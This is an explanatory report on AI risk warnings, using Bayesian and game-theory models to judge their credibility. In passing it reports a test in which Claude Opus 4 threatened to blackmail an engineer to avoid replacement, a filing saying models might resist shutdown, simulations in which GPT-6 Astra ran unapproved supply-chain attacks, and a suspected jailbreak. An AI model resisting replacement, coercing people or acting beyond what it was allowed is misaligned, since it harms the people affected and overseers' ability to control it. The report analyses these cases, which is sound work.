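# AI risk warnings by governments and developers: timing, wording and credibility

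## What an AI risk warning is and who issues one

An AI risk warning is a statement that an artificial intelligence system may cause harm, made to prompt someone to act. The sender issues the warning, and the receiver must decide whether to believe it and act on it. Senders include the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as government laboratories, intelligence agencies, politicians and individual employees. A receiver may be a head of government, a shareholder or a hospital IT administrator.

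AI risk warnings go back at least to 2019, when OpenAI at first held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it could not rule out misuse. This was a precautionary alarm, a warning issued because a danger cannot be ruled out, before anyone has shown that it exists. A capability alarm warns that a system can now do something dangerous, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Anthropic issued one in April 2026 about the hacking skill of its model Claude Mythos Preview. By the end of that year, warnings had become a regular part of politics in Britain and the United States, and many concerned systems that hardly anyone outside the companies had seen.

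### Four claims in one warning

Someone who says that a model is too dangerous to release is usually making four claims at once, and each needs its own evidence:

- Capability: the system can do a certain dangerous thing.
- Pathway: the ability could turn into harm, because someone misuses the system or because it acts on its own.
- Likelihood: harm will probably follow, or will follow with some stated chance.
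- Response: a particular party should take a particular step.

Someone who receives a warning can accept one of its claims and reject another. For example, a model may be able to break into computer networks, but its safeguards may stop nearly everyone from using it that way. Or harm may be likely, but the proposed remedy may be useless.

British officials separated their claims unusually well in a cybersecurity warning of late 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, attack a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that both models broke in on every run they completed, while an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. These results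 are good evidence of capability but weaker evidence of the pathway to harm, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that an ordinary customer would meet.

Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, said that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation today, and that they gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He advised organisations to cut internet access for systems that do not need it, fix flaws within hours, and take offline any old system that nobody can patch or monitor. Haigh granted that none of this advice was new. It also protects against human attackers, so an organisation could sensibly follow it while doubting much of what people say about AI.

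The other pathway, in which a system acts without anyone's instruction, needs different tests. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks nobody had approved more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. This kind of finding describes the model's tendencies, whereas the network test measured its abilities, and neither shows how likely a real-world attack is.

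Separating the claims can also resolve an apparent contradiction. On December 2, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) called new discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to the systems that encrypt sensitive information, but a joint statement by the NSA and two other federal offices said that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports both statements. They are compatible if the first is about what the discoveries make possible and the second is about how likely harm is now. Moving to newer forms of encryption could still be urgent, because the upgrades take time and the NSA said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

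Warnings about human extinction mix claims about current and future AI systems more than most warnings do. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. According to TechSpot, he also said that the risk from current models was low and that he was worried about far more capable systems that AI might help build. Someone who heard only the percentage could easily think it referred to the products now on sale.

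Hubinger was replying to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a warning that AI could end humanity. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon did not answer the essential question of what people should do about it. The complaint is fair because a warning is meant to get someone to act, but it has no bearing on whether the danger is real.

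### Senders and their channels

A developer's most visible channel for warnings is the launch post, which announces a new model. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said that the model, given the right tools and access, "can find previously unknown security flaws" and devise ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, according to Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI cyber risk warnings grow louder as GPT-6 Astra is released*. That sentence could serve as a warning or an advertisement. The system card, in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, gives more detail. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 described a test scenario in which the model threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced.

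Company leaders also issue warnings in essays, which can cover more than a single product. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 38-page essay warning of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would cause civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The securities filing has a narrower purpose, which is to tell investors what could cost them money. A company that wants to sell shares on Wall Street must disclose its risks, and Anthropic, preparing to go public in 2026, gave 93 of its filing's 335 pages to them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares this with 38 of more than 250 pages for its rival SpaceX. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly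 if people misused or weaponised it. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* adds that the company said models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail. The same pages also cover lost staff, lawsuits and the chance that an accident at another AI company leads to regulation of them all.

Government test institutes publish evaluations and also brief ministers. AISI's two directors briefed the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times reports in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* that Burnham read that passage to a parliamentary committee on November 30 and spoke of a dangerous tipping point.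 He asked the institute to publish the letter the same day. In the press release *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street responded to the letter by proposing an international agreement to put before the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The two officials' judgement thus reached the public through a letter, a hearing and a press release.

Security agencies prefer the advisory, a notice that tells the operators of particular systems what to do. The NSA sent one alongside its December 2 statement, telling agencies that work with national security systems to isolate and monitor whatever they could not fix at once. Ministers make speeches, which contain less technical detail and sometimes include a threat of legislation. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers in October 2026 that "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He added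 that the government would legislate wherever necessary, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

Departing staff have no office or budget, but they may know things that outsiders do not, and their resignation is itself news. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported that he left because he thought the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly. His warning received 142 million views on X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

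Some warnings stay private or become public only through a leak. In June 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among technology leaders who privately raised concerns with senior US officials about security risks in Anthropic's newest models, according to one unnamed person who spoke to the news agency Reuters (The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*). On June 12 the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from the models. Anthropic shut off access worldwide and said that officials believed there was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to refuse. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces these events to a phone call from Jassy.

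### Why receivers depend on senders

Nearly all these senders get much of their information from the developers. A company trains a model, tests it and uses it in its own research before putting it on sale, if it ever does. Axios puts the developers' lead at weeks for finished models and at months for early training data on future ones. Developers are therefore often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can see. Their lead on a model shrinks once it is released and others can test it, but not if the company keeps the model to itself.

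The encryption warning of December 2026 is a clear example of an AI risk warning. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. This is a reasonable way to handle a flaw that attackers could use, but it leaves nearly everyone else with little to check. The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning* quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, who urged organisations to change their encryption. He said he had been briefed and that it was a big deal, but added, "No, we can’t give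 you all the details yet."

Government testers narrow the gap, but others set the terms of their access. AISI gets access to models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In September 2026 it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. By October the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Narayan. He conceded that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

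Access shortly before release may in any case come late. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that risks now emerge earlier, while a model is still in development. According to Inc. Russia, the institute's letter to Burnham warned that companies use their strongest models internally for months before the public gets them, so governments and independent researchers may learn late what AI can do. The letter cited Anthropic's figure that Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of the company's research tasks in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Much of the letter's other data also rests on developers' internal estimates, as the institute acknowledged, so the government's warning came partly from the companies themselves.

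### How far a warning should move belief

A receiver who cannot inspect the danger can still ask how much the warning itself is worth as evidence. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Write D for "the danger is real" and W for "the sender issues this warning". P(W | D) is then the probability of the warning if the danger is real. In its odds form the rule is:

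P(D | W) / P(not D | W) = [P(D) / P(not D)] × [P(W | D) / P(W | not D)]

The left side gives the odds that the danger is real after the warning, and P(D) / P(not D) gives the prior odds, which are the odds before it. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose a receiver believes there is a 10% chance of danger, or odds of 1 to 9, and a warning is three times as likely if the danger is real. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, so the warning should raise the receiver's belief to 25%. Counting cases gives the same answer. If 10 of 100 situations are dangerous, and the sender warns in 60% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones, there will be 6 correct warnings and 18 false ones, and 6 out of 24 is 25%. A fairly informative warning can therefore still be wrong three times out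 of four. The sender will also stay silent in 4 dangerous situations and 72 harmless ones, so silence should lower the receiver's belief from 10% to about 5%.

If the sender instead warns in all 100 situations, the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds remain 1 to 9, and the receiver's belief in the danger should stay at 10%, however alarming the language. The receiver therefore needs some idea of what the sender would have said if there had been no danger, which is much harder to find out than what the sender did say.

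The ratio also depends on which of the four claims D stands for. A published test result can be strong evidence that a capability exists but almost no evidence about whether anyone will use it. A receiver can multiply the ratios of several warnings only if each sender decided independently whether to speak. Two independent warnings, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the 10% belief to 50%, but if the second only repeats the first, the belief stays at 25%. On December 2 OpenAI, Anthropic, Cloudflare and Google published nearly identical messages about encryption, which a careful receiver would count as little more than one warning. The fact that OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses separately is stronger evidence than the matching messages.

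A warner's motive affects P(W | not D). Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI hype their products to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them. If the critics are right, the companies would often warn when there is no danger, and the ratio falls towards 1. At a ratio of 1, the warning gives the receiver no reason to move from the initial belief of 10% in either direction. A warner with something to gain may still be right, and the way to find out is to test the claim. OpenAI had a commercial motive when it described GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability at launch, and the model then broke into AISI's hardest simulated network on every run it completed.

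## When a warning carries information: cheap talk and costly signals

Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can use a sender's interests to estimate how often it would warn when there is no danger. The hardest case is cheap talk, a statement that the sender loses nothing by making and that nobody can check. When a developer tells reporters that its unreleased model is frightening, the remark is close to pure cheap talk. It can still carry information, and how much depends on how far the developer's interests differ from its audience's.

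### What a biased sender can still convey

The standard model comes from the economists Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A sender who knows more than the receiver sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both of them. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, works through a simple version. The danger θ is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the sender knows it. The receiver chooses a level of precaution a and wants it to match the danger. The sender wants it to be higher than that by a fixed amount b, the bias. Both mind large errors much more than small ones:

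Receiver's loss = (θ − a)²

Sender's loss = (θ + b − a)²

Suppose that the sender's bias, b, is 0.1 and that the receiver believes any number the sender reports. A sender who sees a danger of 0.5 will report 0.6 and get exactly the precaution it wants. But a receiver who knows about the bias will subtract 0.1, so the sender will add 0.2, and soon exact numbers carry no information. Vague reports can still be informative, because a sender who has only a few words to choose from cannot exaggerate by just a little.

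Crawford and Sobel looked for equilibria, which are pairs of habits, one for sending and one for interpreting, that neither side would gain by changing. In every equilibrium the sender in effect cuts the scale into intervals and reveals only which interval the danger is in. With two messages, "minor" and "serious", the receiver responds to each with the average danger in its interval. If the intervals meet at x, those averages are x/2 and (1 + x)/2. A sender at the boundary must find the two responses equally good, so the precaution it wants, x + b, has to lie halfway between them:

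x + b = ½ × [x/2 + (1 + x)/2], which gives x = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. "Minor" covers dangers from 0 to 0.3 and "serious" covers those from 0.3 to 1, so dangers of 0.35 and 0.95 get the same word. A receiver who hears "serious" can infer only that the danger averages 0.65.

A third word such as "catastrophic" would not help, because too many senders with middling dangers would want to use it. By the same reasoning about boundaries, each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it. With N messages, these extra widths add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than 1 to fit on the scale. *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derives an equivalent limit. At b = 0.1, the extra widths take up 0.4 of the scale with two messages, but would need 1.2 with three. At b = 0.25 or more, even a second message does not fit, so the warnings convey no information. A bias of 0.01 allows seven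 messages, but the strongest still covers every danger above about 0.74.

The direction of the bias matters too. A sender known to exaggerate is vague about large dangers and precise about small ones, so "minor" from such a sender is quite informative. If the sender instead wants precaution to be 0.1 too low, "serious" becomes the more informative word. "Minor" then covers everything up to 0.7, and "serious" means an average of 0.85. An AI developer could be biased in either direction, since alarm may raise its valuation but may also lead a government to restrict its sales. Someone who cannot tell which way a developer is biased will have trouble interpreting even an honest choice of words.

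These habits can be expressed as likelihood ratios. Let D mean that the danger is above 0.5, which has a prior probability of 50%. The sender who exaggerates by 0.1 says "serious" every time D is true and 40% of the time when it is false. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.5, and hearing "serious" should raise the receiver's belief in D to 71%. The same word from the sender who plays danger down by 0.1 would make D certain.

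Even a crude vocabulary of two words is useful. At a bias of 0.1, it cuts the receiver's expected loss by 63% compared with hearing nothing. It also helps the sender, because in this model the sender's expected loss is always the receiver's plus b², the square of the bias. Both do better when messages are more informative, so a developer whose audience expects exaggeration is worse off because of that expectation when it has something true to report.

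The model always has an equilibrium with no communication. If the sender talks at random, the receiver should ignore the message, and if the receiver ignores it, the sender may as well talk at random. Words get their meaning from convention, and Dean remarks that the players could use the names of football teams instead. The model assumes that the receiver knows the sender's bias exactly and that the two interact only once, whereas a developer that issues many warnings can build a good or bad reputation.

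If a sender wants the receiver to say yes to a yes-or-no question whatever the truth is, cheap talk on that question alone cannot be informative. Comparisons may still be informative. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller always wants a sale but has no reason to lie about which good is better, and truthfully saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a company that always wants attention might truthfully say that its model is more worrying for cybersecurity than for biology. This reasoning fails if the company cares which danger people believe in, for example because it also sells security tools.

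A government can also get more credible warnings by having a developer and a government laboratory report separately, and responding to any disagreement between them with a step that both dislike. Each then does best to tell the truth if it expects the other to. This fails if the two agree on a story beforehand.

### Paying to be believed

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from cheap talk to verifiable evidence, which a sender can withhold but cannot fake. A system card belongs somewhere in the middle. The research institute Simula found in *CAISS analysis of Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or on configurations that the public cannot use. Simula added that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic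 disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about how it compares models. For most readers, though, a precise number that outsiders cannot reproduce is close to cheap talk.

A sender who cannot offer proof can send a costly signal, a statement or act that would be too expensive for a sender who did not mean it. The economist Michael Spence formalised the idea in 1973 with education as the example. A degree can tell employers that an applicant is able, even if it teaches nothing useful, as long as getting one is harder for less able people. For a warning, the signal separates sincere senders from insincere ones only if both of these conditions hold:

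Cost to a sincere sender < benefit to a sincere sender

Cost to an insincere sender > benefit to an insincere sender

Suppose being believed is worth $50 million to a firm that fears its own model and wants governments to prepare before an accident, but only $20 million to a firm that just wants attention. If the signal is a delay that costs $10 million, both firms will pay, so the delay doesn't show which one is sincere. If it costs $60 million, neither will pay. Only the sincere firm will pay for a delay that costs between $20 million and $50 million. Outsiders rarely know how much an insincere firm would gain from being believed, so even a large sacrifice may be weak evidence. A sender can also combine costly signals with cheap talk. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) studies how a sender's ability to throw money away publicly expands what cheap talk can convey.

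Even a perfect costly signal shows only that the sender believes what it says. Jacob Coxon gave up a job when he resigned from Anthropic, which is some evidence that he believed his warning about human extinction, but much weaker evidence that he was right. A costly signal is most useful when the sender has information that the receiver lacks, because the sender's belief is then a guide to the facts.

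### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal that a national leader can send. A leader can tie hands, by making a public commitment that will be embarrassing to break, or sink costs, by spending money at once, for example on mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal, but he noted that leaders do bluff in some real cases and that the reason is a puzzle.

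Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two more kinds of costly signal by asking when the sender bears the cost and whether it depends on what the sender later does. He ran four experiments, one for each kind, with 1,707 American adults. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the signal had a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They rated, from 0 to 6, how likely the country was to carry out its threat.

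| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Depends on later conduct? | Rating at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Sunk | At once | No | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | Later | No | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | At once | Yes | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

The wording differed between rows, so the figures are best compared within each row. For the first three kinds of signal, a small cost raised credibility no more than no cost did, perhaps because it suggests that the sender is not fully committed. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both levels. The experiments measured how credible people found a fictional threat, which may differ from how reliable such signals are. People also gave cheap talk some credit, as 54% of those who read about a threat with no sunk cost found it credible.

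*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applied the four kinds of costly signal to AI. The brief's examples mostly concern promises and intentions, but most of them can also support a warning.

A developer ties its hands when it publicly commits to test its models, or to hold back any that prove too dangerous. Such a promise makes its later warnings more credible, because calling a model dangerous then obliges the company to act. The promise loses this effect if the company can easily rewrite it. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its safety policy so that it could release models it had classified as dangerous if competitors had already released comparably risky ones, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). A spokeswoman told Time magazine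 that the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety discussions had yet to gain traction at the federal level. The company said it remained committed to industry-leading safety standards.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), argued that the bar for changing such rules should be much higher, especially when an event is about to trigger them. He wrote that companies should accept some real disadvantages from a rule, even once they think it foolish. He also thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had so far made what seemed good decisions about what to release. Outsiders can also help a sender escape a promise. Quek, in *Untying Hands*, shows experimentally that a rival state can reduce public disapproval of backing down, such as by offering reassurance. Anthropic's exception for competitors' releases has a similar effect,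 since it supplies the excuse in advance.

CSET's examples of sunk costs include large investments in facilities for testing AI. A smaller sunk cost is the work that went into a 244-page system card for Mythos Preview, which the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes as a model that Anthropic had no intention of releasing to the public. Sunk costs fail as signals when the sender would have spent the money anyway. A developer needs to test its models to sell them, so only testing beyond that is a sacrifice, and a long document is cheap for a company with billions in revenue.

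Installment costs are those the sender incurs over time, whatever else it does. CSET suggests tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres and continuing verification of AI systems. It also counts Anthropic's early decision to delay its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue while it waited. However, the sender may stop incurring these costs. Quek points out that they may then need a separate commitment to back them up. In his experiment, even the high installment cost did not significantly improve on no cost.

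A sender pays a reducible cost upfront but can recover some or all of it by acting as promised. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can inspect. A developer that intends to let inspectors in will recover the money through easier inspections. The signal fails if the investment pays off even for a developer that doesn't let them in, which could happen because interpretability also helps engineers fix ordinary faults.

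Reducible costs suit warnings particularly well, because a sender can prepare for the danger it describes. Quek's examples include bomb shelters, which repay their cost only if war comes. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet military intelligence reported that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, and Nikita Khrushchev received the report just before he proposed a settlement. By the same logic, a company that warns of attacks on current encryption is more believable if it has already paid to replace its own, because that money is largely wasted if the attacks never come.

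### When danger is also an advertisement

A developer that warns that its model can break into computer networks is also saying that its product is powerful. Investors and customers may reward the same claim that worries a regulator, and the developer can then make up any losses the warning causes. Warnings about bad brakes or contaminated food do not have this difficulty, because a company that issues one is admitting that its product is poor.

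In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show how a second audience affects a sender's credibility. The sender knows which of two things is true and can speak to each audience privately or to both in public. Each audience responds to what it believes, and the sender cares about both responses. The sender will be honest in public only if, whichever thing is true, honesty benefits it when both responses are counted. In one example, a firm addresses the capital market and a rival considering entering its business. The firm would always like to discourage the rival, so the rival cannot believe anything it says in private. Speaking publicly makes the firm's statements credible to the rival too if the firm cares more about honest dealings with the market, but makes them worthless to both audiences if it cares more about the rival.

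As an invented example, suppose investors' belief that a model is powerful is worth 5 to its developer, whether or not the belief is true. A regulator who believes the model is dangerous will restrict it. The developer loses 8 from the restrictions if the model is harmless, but only 2 if it is dangerous, because the restrictions then also spare the developer an accident. The table shows what the developer gains or loses by saying "dangerous" instead of "harmless".

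| Audience | Model is dangerous | Model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Investors only | +5 | +5 |
| Regulator only | −2 | −8 |
| Both, in public | +3 | −3 |

The developer would always claim danger if it spoke only to investors and always deny it if it spoke only to the regulator, so neither audience could learn anything from a private statement. In public, however, the developer does best to tell the truth, an effect Farrell and Gibbons call mutual discipline. Suppose the regulator becomes lax, so that needless restrictions reduce the developer's payoff by only 3 instead of 8. A false alarm then leaves the developer better off by 2, so it will warn in every case and its warnings will carry no information.

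In this example the warning is informative because the regulator is strict. Real warnings may work similarly. When a US government order in June 2026 led Anthropic to shut off its newest models worldwide, other developers could see that they might lose sales if officials became concerned about a model's dangers. If real warnings do work this way, a public claim of danger made after that month deserves somewhat more weight than the same claim made before it. The effect would be weaker for a developer that expected to escape restriction.

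Private warnings can be more reliable than public ones. Suppose a government helps developers secure dangerous models, so that a true private warning gains the developer 1 and a false one loses it 3. The developer would then tell the truth in private. But if investors also hear the warning and their reaction is worth 5 to the developer, it gains overall even from a false warning. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, where a second audience prevents communication that would have been honest in private. They mention letters of recommendation, whose writers may be less honest if the candidate will read them. This supports the use of confidential briefings, such as the one OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US government about weaknesses in encryption before they said anything publicly. A private warning that could lead to restrictions and wins no public approval is hard to explain as advertising.

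Laboratory evidence supports the general point. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had people play such games and found that adding a second audience changed what the sender told the first. Senders also conveyed more information in games where honesty is theoretically possible. But real companies face more than two audiences. The warnings in Anthropic's share prospectus reached investors, officials, customers and lawyers at once, and nobody outside the company can fill in the table for all of them.

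Holding a product back can be a better signal than talk if the company loses sales by doing so. The loss is the difference between what the company earned and what it could have earned. Running a large model takes many chips, and a company short of them may be unable to offer it to everyone. Suppose its chips would earn $100 million a month serving a new model to the public. If they can earn $90 million by serving it to a few dozen large customers and running older models for everyone else, restraint costs $10 million a month, and the publicity may be worth more than that. If the company could not have served the public at all, holding back costs nothing and is no evidence of sincerity.

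Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos Preview to vetted cybersecurity partners (roughly 50, according to The Next Web) could also reflect a shortage of chips, fear of misuse, or both. If the reason is a shortage, the company should widen access when it gets more chips or finds a way to run the model on fewer. If the reason is fear of misuse, it should wait for better safeguards, or for defenders to fix the flaws the model can find, even if it has chips to spare. If both are true, the restriction supports the warning only to the extent that the company gave up sales it could have made.

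### Why reassurance is harder than a threat

A developer that warns about its own model is usually also asking people to trust it with that model. The warning and the request for trust need different signals. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) draws this distinction for states. In coercive bargaining, a state tries to show that it is determined to get its way, and it has reason to exaggerate how far its goals conflict with the other side's. When it wants to reassure, it tries to show that the goals are compatible and has reason to hide any conflict. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder to make credible, though not impossible.

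One reason is that sincere reassurance usually hurts the sender, while a sincere threat need not. A leader who really will fight loses nothing by threatening war in public, because only a bluffer will have to back down. But a peaceful state that cuts its army to prove its good intentions becomes more vulnerable to everyone else, so it may prefer a smaller gesture that a hostile state can easily copy. A careful AI company has the same problem if it proves its restraint by delaying a model while less careful rivals go ahead.

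Voters may not hold leaders to reassuring promises. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished leaders less for breaking assurances than for failing to carry out threats, or did not punish them at all. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a survey experiment that found public punishment can make assurances credible.

Patell and Guest examine an extreme case of reassurance. Other countries might attack first to stop the United States from developing AI so powerful that it could threaten their survival. Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to convincing these countries that the United States would not use such power against them. The first, the power shift, is that a penalty large enough to restrain a country today may look trivial once AI has made it dominant. The second, the type shift, is that a country's intentions can change, because new leaders take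 office or because power changes the people who hold it.

Given the two conditions for a costly signal, sunk costs work especially badly here. A peaceful America and an aggressive one would both want to avoid a preventive attack, but the aggressive one would gain more by avoiding it, since it would survive to dominate everyone else. It would therefore be willing to spend at least as much as the peaceful one, so no amount of spending tells them apart. Installment costs fail in the same way.

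Tied hands and reducible costs at least penalize later aggression. But a dominant country might not care about its reputation, and its own voters might not object to a broken promise that benefited them. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that a third party holds in escrow and the country loses if it breaks its word. The assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination, and such an arrangement has little precedent. Patell and Guest also consider removing the option of aggression, for instance by building AI systems that reliably refuse to help attack other countries. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee such refusals, and other countries would also need to be sure that there was no secret system that would help.

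They still conclude that several imperfect signals together might reassure other governments enough. Those governments are unlikely to be certain that AI can bring dominance, that the United States will get there first, or that it would abuse the power. If they are unsure, reassurance does not have to convince them completely, only make a preventive war seem not worth the risk.

The power-shift problem may also apply to companies. TBPN Digest observes that Anthropic emphasised safety when it was far from the frontier and loosened its constraints once it competed directly with OpenAI and Google. On this reading, a company's promises while it trails its competitors are a poor guide to what it will do after catching up. Anthropic attributed the change to the lack of progress on federal rules. If that is the reason, we would expect it to restore the stricter commitment once rules bind its competitors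 as well, whereas if the reason is its stronger position, we would expect it to keep the looser policy.

Another obstacle Yoder identifies is that the receiver may not know which concern motivates a reassuring act. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, according to The Next Web. The refusal was costly and is good evidence that Anthropic cares about those two uses. It is much weaker evidence of whether the company would hold back a profitable model that was too dangerous to sell, and in the same period Anthropic gave itself more room to release such models. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that some signals are unintentional and that companies may count costs differently from governments,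 so an outsider can misjudge what an act was meant to show.

Threats depend on reassurance too. Yoder recalls the economist Thomas Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will prevent the shot. Similarly, Kanishka Narayan's threat of British legislation could change developers' behaviour only if they believed that restraint would avert or soften the law.

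## How wording changes what a warning says and does

Two senders with the same evidence and motives can write very different warnings. A warning is accurate if it leads readers to believe what the evidence supports, and persuasive if it changes what they believe or do. A warning can have one of these qualities without the other. Most experiments on wording measure persuasion, because asking people whether they have changed their minds is much easier than finding out whether a forecast about AI was right.

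### One finding, three warnings

Take an invented example. A government laboratory tests an AI model on 40 simulated hospital networks, with the model's safeguards switched off. The model breaks into 12 of them through a flaw in an old remote-access program. The laboratory knows of no real attack of this kind, and its analysts put the chance of one in the next year at 15%. An update that fixes the flaw takes an hour to install. The laboratory could publish any of these advisories:

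> AI can now break into hospitals. An attack could shut down emergency care and cost lives. The danger is serious.

> A vulnerability in certain remote-access software has been identified during AI testing. No incidents have been reported. Organisations are advised to review their security.

> An AI model with its safeguards switched off broke into 12 of the 40 simulated hospital networks we tested, using a flaw in an old remote-access program. We know of no real attack like this and estimate about a 15% chance of one in the next 12 months. If your hospital runs the program, install the update today. It takes about an hour.

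All three fit the facts. A minister who reads the first might consider banning the model, but a hospital manager could not tell from it whether an attack has already happened or how to respond to one. Readers are likely to file the second without acting on it. Its passive verbs leave out who found the flaw and what the AI did, and "no incidents have been reported" would be true even if nobody had looked for any. A technician can act on the third, and an expert can check it, but a hurried reader might misread 12 out of 40 as a 30% chance of a break-in at a real hospital.

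The first advisory also goes beyond what the model can do and describes what might follow. This makes a warning more dramatic but less likely to come true. If the chance of an attack within the year is 15%, and one attack in five would interrupt emergency care, the chance of such an interruption within the year is 3%.

A writer can likewise report either the worst-case cost or the expected cost. Suppose that 49 attacks in 50 would cost £2 million and the other one £100 million. The average attack then costs about £4 million, and the expected loss over the year is 15% of that, or £0.6 million. The laboratory could truthfully print £100 million, £2 million or £0.6 million. A reader who saw only the £100 million figure would expect far too large a loss. But leaving out the worst case would hide about half of the expected loss, because the rare attack is so expensive.

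The word "and" can limit what a denial rules out. When US officials denied "an immediate and widespread threat" to encryption, they did not rule out a threat that was immediate but narrow, or one that was widespread but a few years away.

### What readers take "likely" to mean

In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies that year was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent, who sat on the board that had drafted the estimate, said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was surprised because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they had meant when they agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from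 20% to 80%.

Kent concluded that analysts should say "possible" only when they could not estimate the odds, and should never strengthen it with words like "serious" or "distinct". For everything else, he proposed five phrases, each with a percentage. His list of synonyms groups "we believe" with "probable", at about 75%, and "could" with "possible", which has no percentage. The AI Security Institute's directors used both terms in their letter to Andy Burnham, when they wrote that they believed AI could outpace human control.

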